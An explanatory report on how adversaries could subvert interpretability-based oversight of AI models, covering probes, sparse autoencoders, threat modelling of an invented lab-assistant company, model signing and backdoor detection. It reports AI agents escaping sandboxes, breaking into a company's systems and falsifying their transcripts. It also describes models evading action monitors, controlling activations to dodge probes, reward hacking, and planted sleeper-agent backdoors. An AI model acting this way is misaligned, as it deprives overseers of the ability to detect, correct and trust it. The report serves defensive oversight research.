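# Where an adversary can intervene in interpretability-based oversight

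## What it means to oversee a model by looking inside it

Interpretability-based oversight means judging an AI model by inspecting its internal computation, as well as the text it writes and the actions it takes. Researchers call such methods white-box. Black-box methods use only the model's output, including any reasoning it writes before answering. Developers and government testers use white-box methods to look for faults that the output may not show, such as a hidden goal or behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. But nobody sees a model's computation directly, so the person who decides whether to release the model relies on training data, software, other AI models and human analysts. An adversary who controls any of these may be able to make a dangerous model look safe. That adversary might be an outside attacker, a supplier, an employee or the inspected model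 itself.

### Weights, layers and activations

A language model is a long calculation. Software cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. For each token, a layer draws in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the numbers in that token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

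Weights are the numbers that define a model. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes an input, so they change from one input to the next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, to the running list for a token. The fixed list is part of the weights, and the strength of firing is an activation.

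An analyst can recompute a model's activations months later, give or take some rounding, if the records include the weights and the exact input, but a transcript alone is not enough.

### How tools read activations

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, which a person can't interpret just by reading them. Three kinds of tools turn it into something usable.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and scores them for one property, such as harmful intent. The commonest kind is linear:

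score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation at one layer for one token, w is a list of coefficients of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the input. To find w and b, a developer runs examples that have the property and examples that lack it through the model, records the activations, and fits w and b so that the two groups' scores are as far apart as possible.

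Suppose h had only three numbers. Take w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), b = −0.5 and a threshold of 0.5. A request that produces h = (2, −1, 0.5) scores 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the probe flags it. Another request, with h = (1, 0.5, 1), scores 0.8 + 0.15 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.05 and passes. Lowering the threshold to zero would flag both. This would raise the probe's recall (the share of harmful requests it flags) if the second request is harmful, or its false positive rate (the share of harmless requests it flags) if the request is harmless. Whoever sets a probe's threshold therefore has to trade off missing harmful requests against flagging harmless ones.

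With real activations the sum has thousands of terms instead of three, but it still takes far less computation than running the model. A probe is limited by its examples. It picks up whatever separates the two groups, so if the harmful examples also happened to be the long ones, it may have learned length. It also gives no information about a property that nobody labeled.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network with two halves. One half converts h into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of them zero. The other half rebuilds h from the few that are not:

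h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learned in training, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and also penalises using many features at once. As a result, individual features often correspond to something a person can recognise. An analyst or a language model then reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a label such as "refusing a request". The label is a guess from examples, and nothing in the mathematics of the autoencoder guarantees that it is correct.

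The third kind of tool uses a language model to describe an activation in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which learns to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Sentences can express far more than a score or a label, but they can be false even when they are fluent. Sparse autoencoders and language-model tools are both explainers, the general name for anything that turns activations into something a person can read.

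This training may not be necessary, since a model's own neurons can be read without it. Shone and Dunlap tested this on models with public weights, choosing neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Labels therefore still improve accuracy when a developer knows what to look for and can gather examples of it. Explainers are useful when the developer does not know what to look for.

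### Auditing, monitoring and investigating

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, published *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The report divides oversight into three jobs: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The same tools can serve all three, but the working conditions differ a good deal.

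An auditor has time, can choose the inputs and can run compute-intensive tools, but the model may detect the audit. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests for deception are losing value because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour. Internal inspection can help. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to find cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without saying so in its output. They checked the findings with independent methods, which makes the evidence stronger than the NLA explanations alone.

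Monitoring has to keep up with live traffic, which favors tools that need little compute, such as linear probes. Developers have begun to run these probes in some products. In September 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported, in *Models know when they're reward hacking*, that it had found a clear internal signal accompanying reward hacking, which is cheating on the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Its probes detect that signal in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has an interest in the result, but detecting reward hacking is a natural use for probes because the developer knows the fault in advance and can collect examples of it.

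An investigation starts from an episode that has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on site. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a post on Henry's personal blog (Henry, 2026). METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 for the words "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither. Nobody could have looked inside the main model afterwards, because it was no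 longer available to METR or, by OpenAI's account, to OpenAI's researchers.

Henry sees this episode as a reason to read models' internals. It is at least as good a reason to turn on existing monitoring tools. OpenAI stated that its ordinary monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. The episode does show that transcripts are poor evidence about an agent that can edit them, and that investigators can get better evidence only if someone has kept the model.

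### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker signal

For the past few years, reading a model's text has been the best way to see what it is doing. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the Institute and elsewhere, recommended this practice but warned that the signal may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those that saw only actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, repeated the warning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* and advised against training models to make their reasoning "look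 nice".

*Loss of Oversight* explained the warning in detail. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Models might come to reason in internal states instead of text, or store their memories as lists of numbers that nobody can read. They might also get better at gaming tests, which was already happening. The experts disagreed about several of these pathways, including whether architectures that reason internally will become dominant. In May, UK AISI's own summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, judged that existing techniques largely worked well on current systems. However, those techniques relied on properties of the systems that no one had guaranteed.

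Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening in the Institute's pre-release tests of new models, some faster than the Institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

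The Institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused the task, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

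None of this shows that models hide bad intent in ordinary use. The tests of controlled reasoning used explicit instructions, and the Institute gave no figure for how often the behaviour appears without them. A model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing out its reasoning may have nothing to conceal. But part of the argument for relying on written reasoning was that models could not do difficult tasks without it, and that is now true of fewer tasks.

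The trend also looks hard for developers to reverse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that later stages of training can increase models' control over what their written reasoning shows. The study acknowledges that these two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Still, better text prediction is much of what developers pay for, and few will give it up to keep a monitor working.

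*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly on a long-term programme to understand neural networks completely. The team now gives more of its effort to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that the model does not put into words. Lindsey cites the decline of black-box monitoring, with the example of Mythos 5.2 solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and a growing need to find the causes of incidents in which models have attacked real systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

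Priorities are evidence of need, but the tools may not be ready to meet it. In May the Institute judged white-box methods "a promising backstop" but not yet mature enough to make up for what is being lost elsewhere. Taylor, summarising the report, separates simple probes, which developers have started to use in production, from more advanced techniques, which auditors use experimentally and which are not ready for broad safety-critical use. In a passage that Henry quotes, Google DeepMind's team says most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long stretches in complex environments, which is where the worrying incidents have occurred. White-box methods could also become less effective, since the Institute lists internal representations that humans can interpret among the properties that may not last.

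### The five links of the chain

Anyone who relies on internal inspection therefore relies on young tools, and on everything those tools depend on. Five links carry the evidence from the model to a decision:

1. The weights come out of training, and an adversary who tampers with the training data or swaps the finished file can plant a fault before the inspection begins.
2. Activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run, so the choice of inputs determines which faults have a chance to appear.
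3. Explainers, and probes alongside them, convert activations into sentences, labels or scores, and a wrong result can look exactly like a right one.
4. Readers, whether human analysts or AI models assisting them, decide what those results mean, and a plausible false explanation can lead them astray.
5. Reports take the readers' conclusions to the people who decide on release or shutdown, and anyone able to alter a report or the logs beneath it can undo sound work at the other four links.

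## Mapping the inspection chain and who could change each part

To defend the five links, a developer has to work out who can reach each one and what they could do there. Security engineers' standard method for this is threat modelling. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces it to asking what you are building, what could go wrong, what you will do about it and whether you did a good job. In practice, engineers draw how data moves through the system, list the threats, choose countermeasures and check for gaps. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, the last question is only whether the job was "good enough", which is more realistic because nobody can list every threat.

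In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to people who supervise AI systems. They point out that human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, gives attackers a new target, because disabling or misleading the overseers removes a safeguard. They therefore treat the whole arrangement, including the staff, as a single IT application. The paper covers staff who monitor a system's outputs and operating data, and only briefly discusses tools that explain a model's decisions. The method also works for inspecting activations, but the map needs some changes.

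### Drawing the data flows

The first step produces a data flow diagram, which shows the parties and processes, the data that passes between them, and the trust boundaries that the data crosses. Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene as a privilege, so someone who can shut a model down ranks above it. They find five boundaries:

- between users and the AI system
- between users and the oversight staff, who receive users' complaints and reports
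- between the AI system and the staff, who monitor it and can intervene
- between the staff and their superiors, who receive reports and give instructions
- between the staff and an external advisory board, which issues guidelines but has no rights inside the system

An attacker can get in at three points: the users' login, the staff login and the superiors' access. Information can leak out at three others: the AI system's output, the response to a staff login and the reports to superiors.

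The diagram also needs a list of what is worth protecting. The paper lists two physical assets (staff credentials and user data) and seven abstract ones. Three of the seven are the usual aims of IT security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four are conditions for oversight to work. Staff must understand the system (epistemic access), be able to change what it does (causal power), be in control of their own actions (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

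Marram, an invented company, will be the example from here on. It sells an AI assistant to chemistry laboratories. It began with an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anybody can download, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples of the work it will do. Data moves through Marram's inspection chain like this:

1. A hosting site supplies the open-weight model, along with an NLA that somebody else trained to explain it.
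2. A data supplier sells Marram the conversations for fine-tuning, and also the labelled examples for training a probe that detects harmful intent.
3. Customers send requests to the assistant. Before each release, Marram's staff also choose test inputs for an audit.
4. The model's activations go to the probe, which scores every live request, and to the NLA, which Marram runs only in audits.
5. The probe's alerts and the NLA's sentences go to two analysts.
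6. The analysts send their findings to Marram's managers, who set the deadlines and decide on release.
7. The managers send a report to a regulator.

Ditz and colleagues' diagram does not include the two suppliers, since its earliest entry point is a user logging in. The paper does discuss poisoned training data as a threat, but a map for internal inspection has to show where that data would enter. It also has to show storage, which the diagram omits. Marram keeps weights, test inputs, activations and reports in files, and someone could alter any of these files after one person writes it and before another reads it. The regulator is also an addition, because reports in the paper go no further than the staff's superiors.

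The most important change is in the fifth flow. Ditz and colleagues put the staff and their software on the same side of every boundary, which is reasonable when the software is a dashboard. But an NLA is a trained model, in Marram's case one trained by strangers, and it works from activations that come from the model under suspicion. Marram should therefore draw a boundary between its tools and its analysts, and treat an explanation as information from a less trusted source. This is consistent with the paper's approach, since Ditz and colleagues kept their diagram general so that others could fill in the details.

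### Listing the threats

For the second step, Ditz and colleagues use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types whose initials spell its name. In Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, engineers go through the diagram element by element and look for each type. Microsoft also pairs each type with the property it breaks, listed in the middle column here.

| Threat | Property it breaks | Example at Marram |
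|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | Authentication | Someone logs in with an analyst's stolen password and marks an alert as reviewed |
| Tampering: changing data or code without permission | Integrity | An engineer quietly raises the probe's threshold, so it flags fewer requests |
| Repudiation: denying an action | Non-repudiation | An analyst deletes a worrying explanation and later denies having seen it, and no record can settle the matter |
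| Information disclosure: letting someone see data they have no right to see | Confidentiality | An NLA explanation repeats a customer's trade secret, and a contractor reads it |
| Denial of service: making a system unavailable | Availability | A flood of harmless requests that trip the probe keeps the analysts from reaching the real alerts |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have | Authorization | The assistant, working as an agent, gains permission to write to the folder that holds its own activations |

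The disclosure example is easy to overlook because people think of explanations as a safety measure. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, argues that no explanation method is inherently safe to share. How much an explanation leaks depends on the deployment, the permissions and who receives it. Marram would have to decide separately who may read NLA output and who may read customers' requests.

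The sources use "repudiation" differently. Microsoft means denying that one did something. Ditz and colleagues mean carrying out forbidden operations that the system fails to track, so they include bribery, coercion and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Microsoft's narrower meaning suits Marram better because it leads directly to a remedy, which is to keep records that the person under suspicion cannot rewrite.

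Many of the threats found with STRIDE have nothing to do with AI. Ditz and colleagues use the example of an eye clinic where an AI system reads retinal scans and doctors check its suggestions. Three of their six example threats start with a patient who has access to an unattended computer or scanner. The clinic can address these with simple measures, such as allowing only registered devices to connect and not leaving patients alone with the equipment. A company should fix basic weaknesses, such as analysts sharing a password, before it commissions an advanced explainer.

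STRIDE also misses failures that nobody causes. Suppose Marram's NLA reports that the model is "checking a safety rule" when it isn't. If nobody altered the NLA, none of the six types applies, yet the analysts are just as misled. The list of assets helps here. If we ask of each flow whether the analysts would still understand the model, we find confabulations as well as attacks, along with subtler failures in reading. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats human comprehension as something an attacker can target, and notes that a concise summary can hide uncertainty and a well-written one can lead a reviewer to overlook missing evidence.

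Although *Graph of Effort* (2025) is about a different problem, it describes STRIDE-AI, an extension of STRIDE to deployed AI systems, which gives Marram a starting point. But neither STRIDE nor STRIDE-AI identifies the people Marram should worry about.

### Who can reach which link

A weakness can be harmless or serious depending on who can exploit it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates what an attacker can do from what an attacker knows. For AI systems that make predictions, it lists six capabilities: control of the training data, its labels, the model, the test data and the source code, and the ability to send queries. An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the system) to black-box (little or nothing, with access only through the ordinary interface). "White-box" here refers to the attacker's knowledge, not to an auditor's methods.

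The table applies this split to Marram.

| Adversary | Can read | Can change | Links it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | The assistant's replies, including refusals | Its own requests | Inputs, and through them the probe's scores |
| Data supplier | The data it sells and Marram's specification for it | Training conversations; the probe's examples and labels | Weights; probe |
| Weight supplier | The original model and the NLA, but not Marram's traffic | Both files, before Marram downloads them | Weights; explainer |
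| Developer with a stake in the result | Everything | Which model the auditor sees, the test inputs, the scope of the audit, the wording of the report | All five |
| Insider | Whatever the insider's account can open | Thresholds, files or logs, depending on the account | Any link the account opens |
| Inspected model | Its input and, to a limited extent, its own activations; as an agent, any file its tools can open | Its output and, to a limited extent, its activations; as an agent, any file it can write to | Explainer and probe; readers and reports if it can write to their files |
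| Training process (no intent) | The training data and any score used as a reward | All the weights | Weights, and through them what the probe and explainer pick up |

The developer has its own row because, from the regulator's side of the last boundary, Marram's managers are the party with the most access and a strong interest in a good result. This may surprise the managers, who think of themselves as the defenders. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much an auditor's own access matters against a dishonest developer. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who answers the auditor's queries with the model's responses to other inputs. They scored the auditor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing. An auditor who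 saw only the final yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 regardless of how much data and computing power it had. Adding the model's raw score and then all its internal layers raised the auditor's score to about 0.69, averaged over the different data and computing budgets.

Internal access helps, but 0.69 is some way from reliable, and this was a fairly easy case. The classifiers took only five numbers as input, and the simulated developer handed over genuine activations, though from the wrong input. A developer who fabricated activations would be harder to catch, and Goyal and colleagues say an auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and many samples to check for consistency. A developer may not need to fake anything if it can set the terms of the inspection. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach were limited to seven questions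 agreed beforehand, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accounts for this problem in its four assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors have a few weeks of access through an ordinary software interface, largely trust the company's statements, and cannot detect intentional concealment. Auditors first get white-box access to all models at the third level, but they assume that the monitoring works as intended and could miss a sophisticated deception that compromised it. Only the fourth level is meant to withstand well-resourced cheating, and the paper describes it as infeasible as of January 2026.

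The inspected model can intervene to the extent that it can alter the signals its overseers read. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of "read" and "write" access to activations. When models were only told not to think about a concept, linear probes set to a 1% false positive rate detected it in just 5–21% of cases. This figure overstates the threat because the models were copying out an unrelated sentence and had no use for the concept, so in many cases there may have been little to detect. A model that had to reason about a harmful plan while hiding it would face a much harder task.

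*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found that, with the sentence fixed, only three of ten models showed significant control of their activations. No model could confine the effect to a layer the researchers named, and within most model families the newer models scored lower on control overall. But Kowalski and colleagues found that a model's size does not predict how much control it has, so Marram would have to measure its own model's control. File access is the more urgent worry for an assistant that works as an agent, because the agents in the July breach falsified parts of their transcripts without needing to control their activations.

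The table includes the training process because it can undermine the inspection as an adversary would, even if nobody intends it to. If Marram rewarded its model for getting low scores from the probe, training might make the model less harmful, or it might only change the activations until the probe no longer detected the harm. Looking for someone who had tampered with the system would not reveal the second outcome.

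### Choosing countermeasures and looking for gaps

Ditz and colleagues offer six general countermeasures: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about a system's components, staff training, and red teaming, in which an independent group attacks the system to find its flaws. They call these a minimum set and did not test how well any of them work for oversight. The measures are aimed mainly at people who break in. For example, encrypting Marram's activations in transit would stop an eavesdropper but not a supplier who altered the weights before Marram downloaded them.

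Explainers need checks of their own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes that human experts review a random sample of explanations, for instance 5%, and that auditors repeat runs under different settings, try the explainer on cases with known answers and report error rates with every finding. Sampling gives a fair estimate of how often the NLA is wrong, but it is much worse at catching a few errors that matter. If ten of Marram's explanations were dangerously false, a 5% sample would miss all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the tests with known answers are worth the extra effort.

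The final step is the most likely to be skipped, and even Ditz and colleagues leave it implicit in their discussion. Marram can do it by going through the table of adversaries row by row. For each link that an adversary reaches, someone writes down which check would reveal a change to that link and whether the same adversary could also alter that check.

The problem in the second row is that the data supplier provided both the conversations that shaped the model and the examples that taught the probe what harmful intent looks like. It could plant a behaviour in the conversations and leave anything resembling it out of the probe's examples. The weight supplier is in a similar position, since the hosting site supplied both the model and the NLA. Neither of Marram's two checks on its model is therefore independent of the supplier it is supposed to guard against. Marram could fix this by labelling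 some of the probe's examples itself and getting a second explainer from elsewhere.

Independence matters among staff as well. In the eye clinic, doctors use the AI system to make diagnoses and also oversee it, so a doctor who reports one of its mistakes may have to admit to a medical error of their own. Ditz and colleagues call this role duality and recommend several layers of oversight with power divided among different people. Marram would have the same conflict if its analysts had also fine-tuned the model.

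Countermeasures can also open new gaps. If Marram hires an outside auditor and hands over weights and activations, the auditor's accounts give an adversary another way in. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has published a matrix of the risks that different kinds of third-party access carry. According to a summary by Smart Thinking, RUSI recommends giving evaluators only the access and data they need, for a limited time. Deeper audits require more access, so Marram will have to weigh their benefits against the added risk for each audit it commissions.

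### Saying who a defence works against

Suppose Marram tells the regulator that its probe is robust but never says what would count as a failure. Marram can then keep dismissing counterexamples. When a critic points out that any engineer with the right account could switch the probe off, Marram says that isn't what it meant by robust. The critic then finds a customer who got past the probe after 50,000 attempts, and Marram says that no real customer would try that many times.

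After a run of published defences for image classifiers and similar systems had quickly proved ineffective, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argued that a claim about a defence has to state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Otherwise, either no experiment can contradict the claim or, if the adversary may do anything at all, it is trivially false. An attack that relies on access outside the stated assumptions may be useful to know about, but it does not refute the claim.

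They advise assuming that the adversary fully understands the defence. Marram may keep a few things secret, such as the probe's coefficients, but only if it could easily replace them after a leak and nobody could work them out by sending requests. For the same reason, the people who test a defence should know how it works and try hard to beat it. Random testing is a poor substitute. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000). Someone deliberately searching for the failure may find it far sooner.

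Stating the attacker's access also makes published results usable. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes an attacker who can read and rewrite a model's weights file, such as a malicious maintainer, but cannot see the victim's queries, outputs or activations once the model is in use. Marram can match that assumption to its weight-supplier row and ignore it for customers. A success rate from that setting is not directly comparable with one for customers who can only type requests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots, gives the same warning about success rates in general.

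The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to say which threat actors they considered and what they assumed. An example conclusion in *Frontier AI Auditing* starts with "Within our three-week evaluation using API access", so a reader learns the limits before the result. Marram's claim, with invented figures, might read:

> In September, five testers tried to get harmful chemistry requests past our probe. They knew how it worked but not its coefficients, could each send 10,000 requests, and saw only the assistant's replies. The probe flagged 88% of the 600 harmful requests they settled on, at a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary customer traffic. We assumed that nobody had altered the weights, the threshold or the logs. We did not test whether the model can lower its own score. This result no longer applies if we retrain the model or the probe.

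This claim is less impressive than "robust", but it is much more useful to a regulator, because anyone with the same access can repeat the test and the regulator can see from the assumptions which links need evidence from elsewhere. It also matters that the claim covers only "harmful chemistry requests". With full access and the most data, Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other types. The regulator may therefore learn little from Marram's 88% about requests for help with hacking.

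## Checking where the weights came from and whether they hide a backdoor

Marram's weight supplier and data supplier could each plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger such as a phrase, a topic or a date. Without the trigger the assistant behaves normally, so ordinary tests will probably miss it. Marram can trace where the data and weights came from, verify the signatures on the files, compare the model with one it trusts, and scan it for backdoors. The first two checks take little effort and should come first, but they test the suppliers' records and signatures more than the model itself.

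### Tracing the data and the weights

A provenance record lists where a model's data and weights came from and who has handled them since. Marram's record would name the developer of the open-weight model, the version Marram downloaded, the source of each batch of conversations and the engineer who ran the fine-tuning. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, works towards making such records tamper-proof.

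Even a perfect record shows only who handled the data, not whether they were honest or careful. Checking the data itself is hard because an attacker may need to poison very little of it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant, even for large models. Suppose 500 poisoned conversations are enough, and Marram's supplier hid them among a million. A reviewer who read 200 conversations at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. Reading more may not help, since *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

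The record is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a batch turns out to be poisoned, Marram can look up which of its models were trained on it.

### What a signature proves

A downloaded model comes with code as well as weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that an attacker can put malware in the files, so that loading the model runs it. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they won't find a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are just numbers and contain no malicious program.

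Signing protects the files on their way to Marram. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for it, which works like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight.
2. The software lists all the hashes and signs the list with a private key that only the publisher holds.
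3. Marram's software computes the hashes again from the files it received, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

One signature can cover the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets together. If the check succeeds, Marram knows that the holder of the key signed exactly these files. Neither the hosting site nor anyone who broke into it can have swapped them afterwards.

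This depends on the key being the right one and still secret. The Sigstore signing service helps by recording signing events in a log that people can add to but not rewrite. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* software, anyone verifying a model can confirm that it appears in the log. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default because it prevents a publisher from giving, without being noticed, different versions of a model to different users.

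A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it was safe at that point. A malicious publisher can validly sign a model after training a backdoor into it, and an honest publisher can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data. OpenSSF points out that different teams generally train and deploy a foundation model, so the deployer usually knows little about what happened before it was signed.

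Marram should also sign the weights it fine-tunes. If the auditor records their hash, someone can check the released file against it. That would catch a swap between the audit and the launch, but showing that the servers answering customers run that file takes further evidence.

### Comparing the model with one Marram trusts

Hashes can't help Marram judge the fine-tuning, because it meant to change the weights. Marram can run the same prompts through the old and new models and look for those on which the activations differ most. But fine-tuning shifts activations a little on nearly every prompt, and a backdoor can be hard to distinguish from those harmless shifts.

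Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, deal with this by removing the harmless shifts first. They take a reference model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. Each new prompt x then gets a score, added up over all layers:

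s(x) = Σ ‖h_suspect(x) − h_reference(x)‖

The bars stand for the length of the difference between the two activations. An analyst reads the prompts with the highest scores. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning also tend to score high, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. For example, one of the test models produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, and an analyst could find that trigger through prompts with a similar meaning.

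The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and graded each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 puts the groups most relevant to the backdoor at the top. With the better of two scoring rules, the ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a poisoned model from an outside team scored 0.91, against 0.31. For another outside model, which answers with an insult when given a fixed string, the ranking scored only 0.40, against 0.17.

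These results are promising, but the test was easier than real use. The researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include some. Marram's collection might not include any. The method also only produces a ranking, so even a clean model has a top ten, and someone has to decide whether it looks suspicious.

The choice of reference determines which supplier the comparison can expose. If Marram uses the original open-weight model, it may find what the data supplier planted. A backdoor from the weight supplier would probably be in both models, so the comparison would miss it. Haselhorst and colleagues allow the reference to come from a different model family, so Marram could check its download against another developer's model if it trusts that developer more.

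### How activations give a backdoor away

A backdoored model has to detect whether the trigger is present and change its behavior accordingly. Its activations in at least one layer should therefore differ between prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. Researchers call this latent separability.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors in small models that switched from English to French or German when they saw a fixed sequence of tokens. Sparse autoencoder features separated the triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so a defender who finds them may know when the backdoor fires but not how to stop it.

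Anthropic had tested a very simple version of this idea in 2024. Its researchers had built "sleeper agents", including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. They wanted a probe that needed no examples of the trigger or of the bad code, and Anthropic describes how they made it:

1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activation on the last token at a middle layer.
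2. They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The difference served as the probe's coefficients, w.
3. They ran test prompts through the model, recorded the activation h at the same point before the model had written anything, and computed w·h.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 at identifying prompts that would trigger the backdoor. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and bad behaviours. It did not separate the prompts in a model without a backdoor.

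Two other controls make the result less impressive. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Directions derived from questions unrelated to danger, each with one plainly false answer, reached 0.987. The signal was apparently so large that many methods would have found it. In some cases, the largest source of variation among the activations on coding prompts was whether the backdoor would fire.

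Anthropic's researchers warned that the way they planted the backdoors may have created this signal. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly objects that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. We therefore can't infer from the 99% figure that probes would catch a model that had learned to deceive without anyone intending it. Marram's case is a little closer to the experiment, since a malicious supplier would also plant its backdoor through training. But that supplier would have a strong reason to make the signal smaller.

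The probe also has nothing to detect until somebody sends the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting the moment a model acts on it. Marram could run such a probe on live requests, but to catch a backdoor before release, it needs either test inputs that happen to include the trigger or a scanner that works without the trigger.

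### Scanners that work without the trigger

For image classifiers, such scanners already work well. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, measure how easily one class overpowers another inside the model. Take v_b, an activation typical of class b, and v_k, one typical of class k, and blend them:

(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

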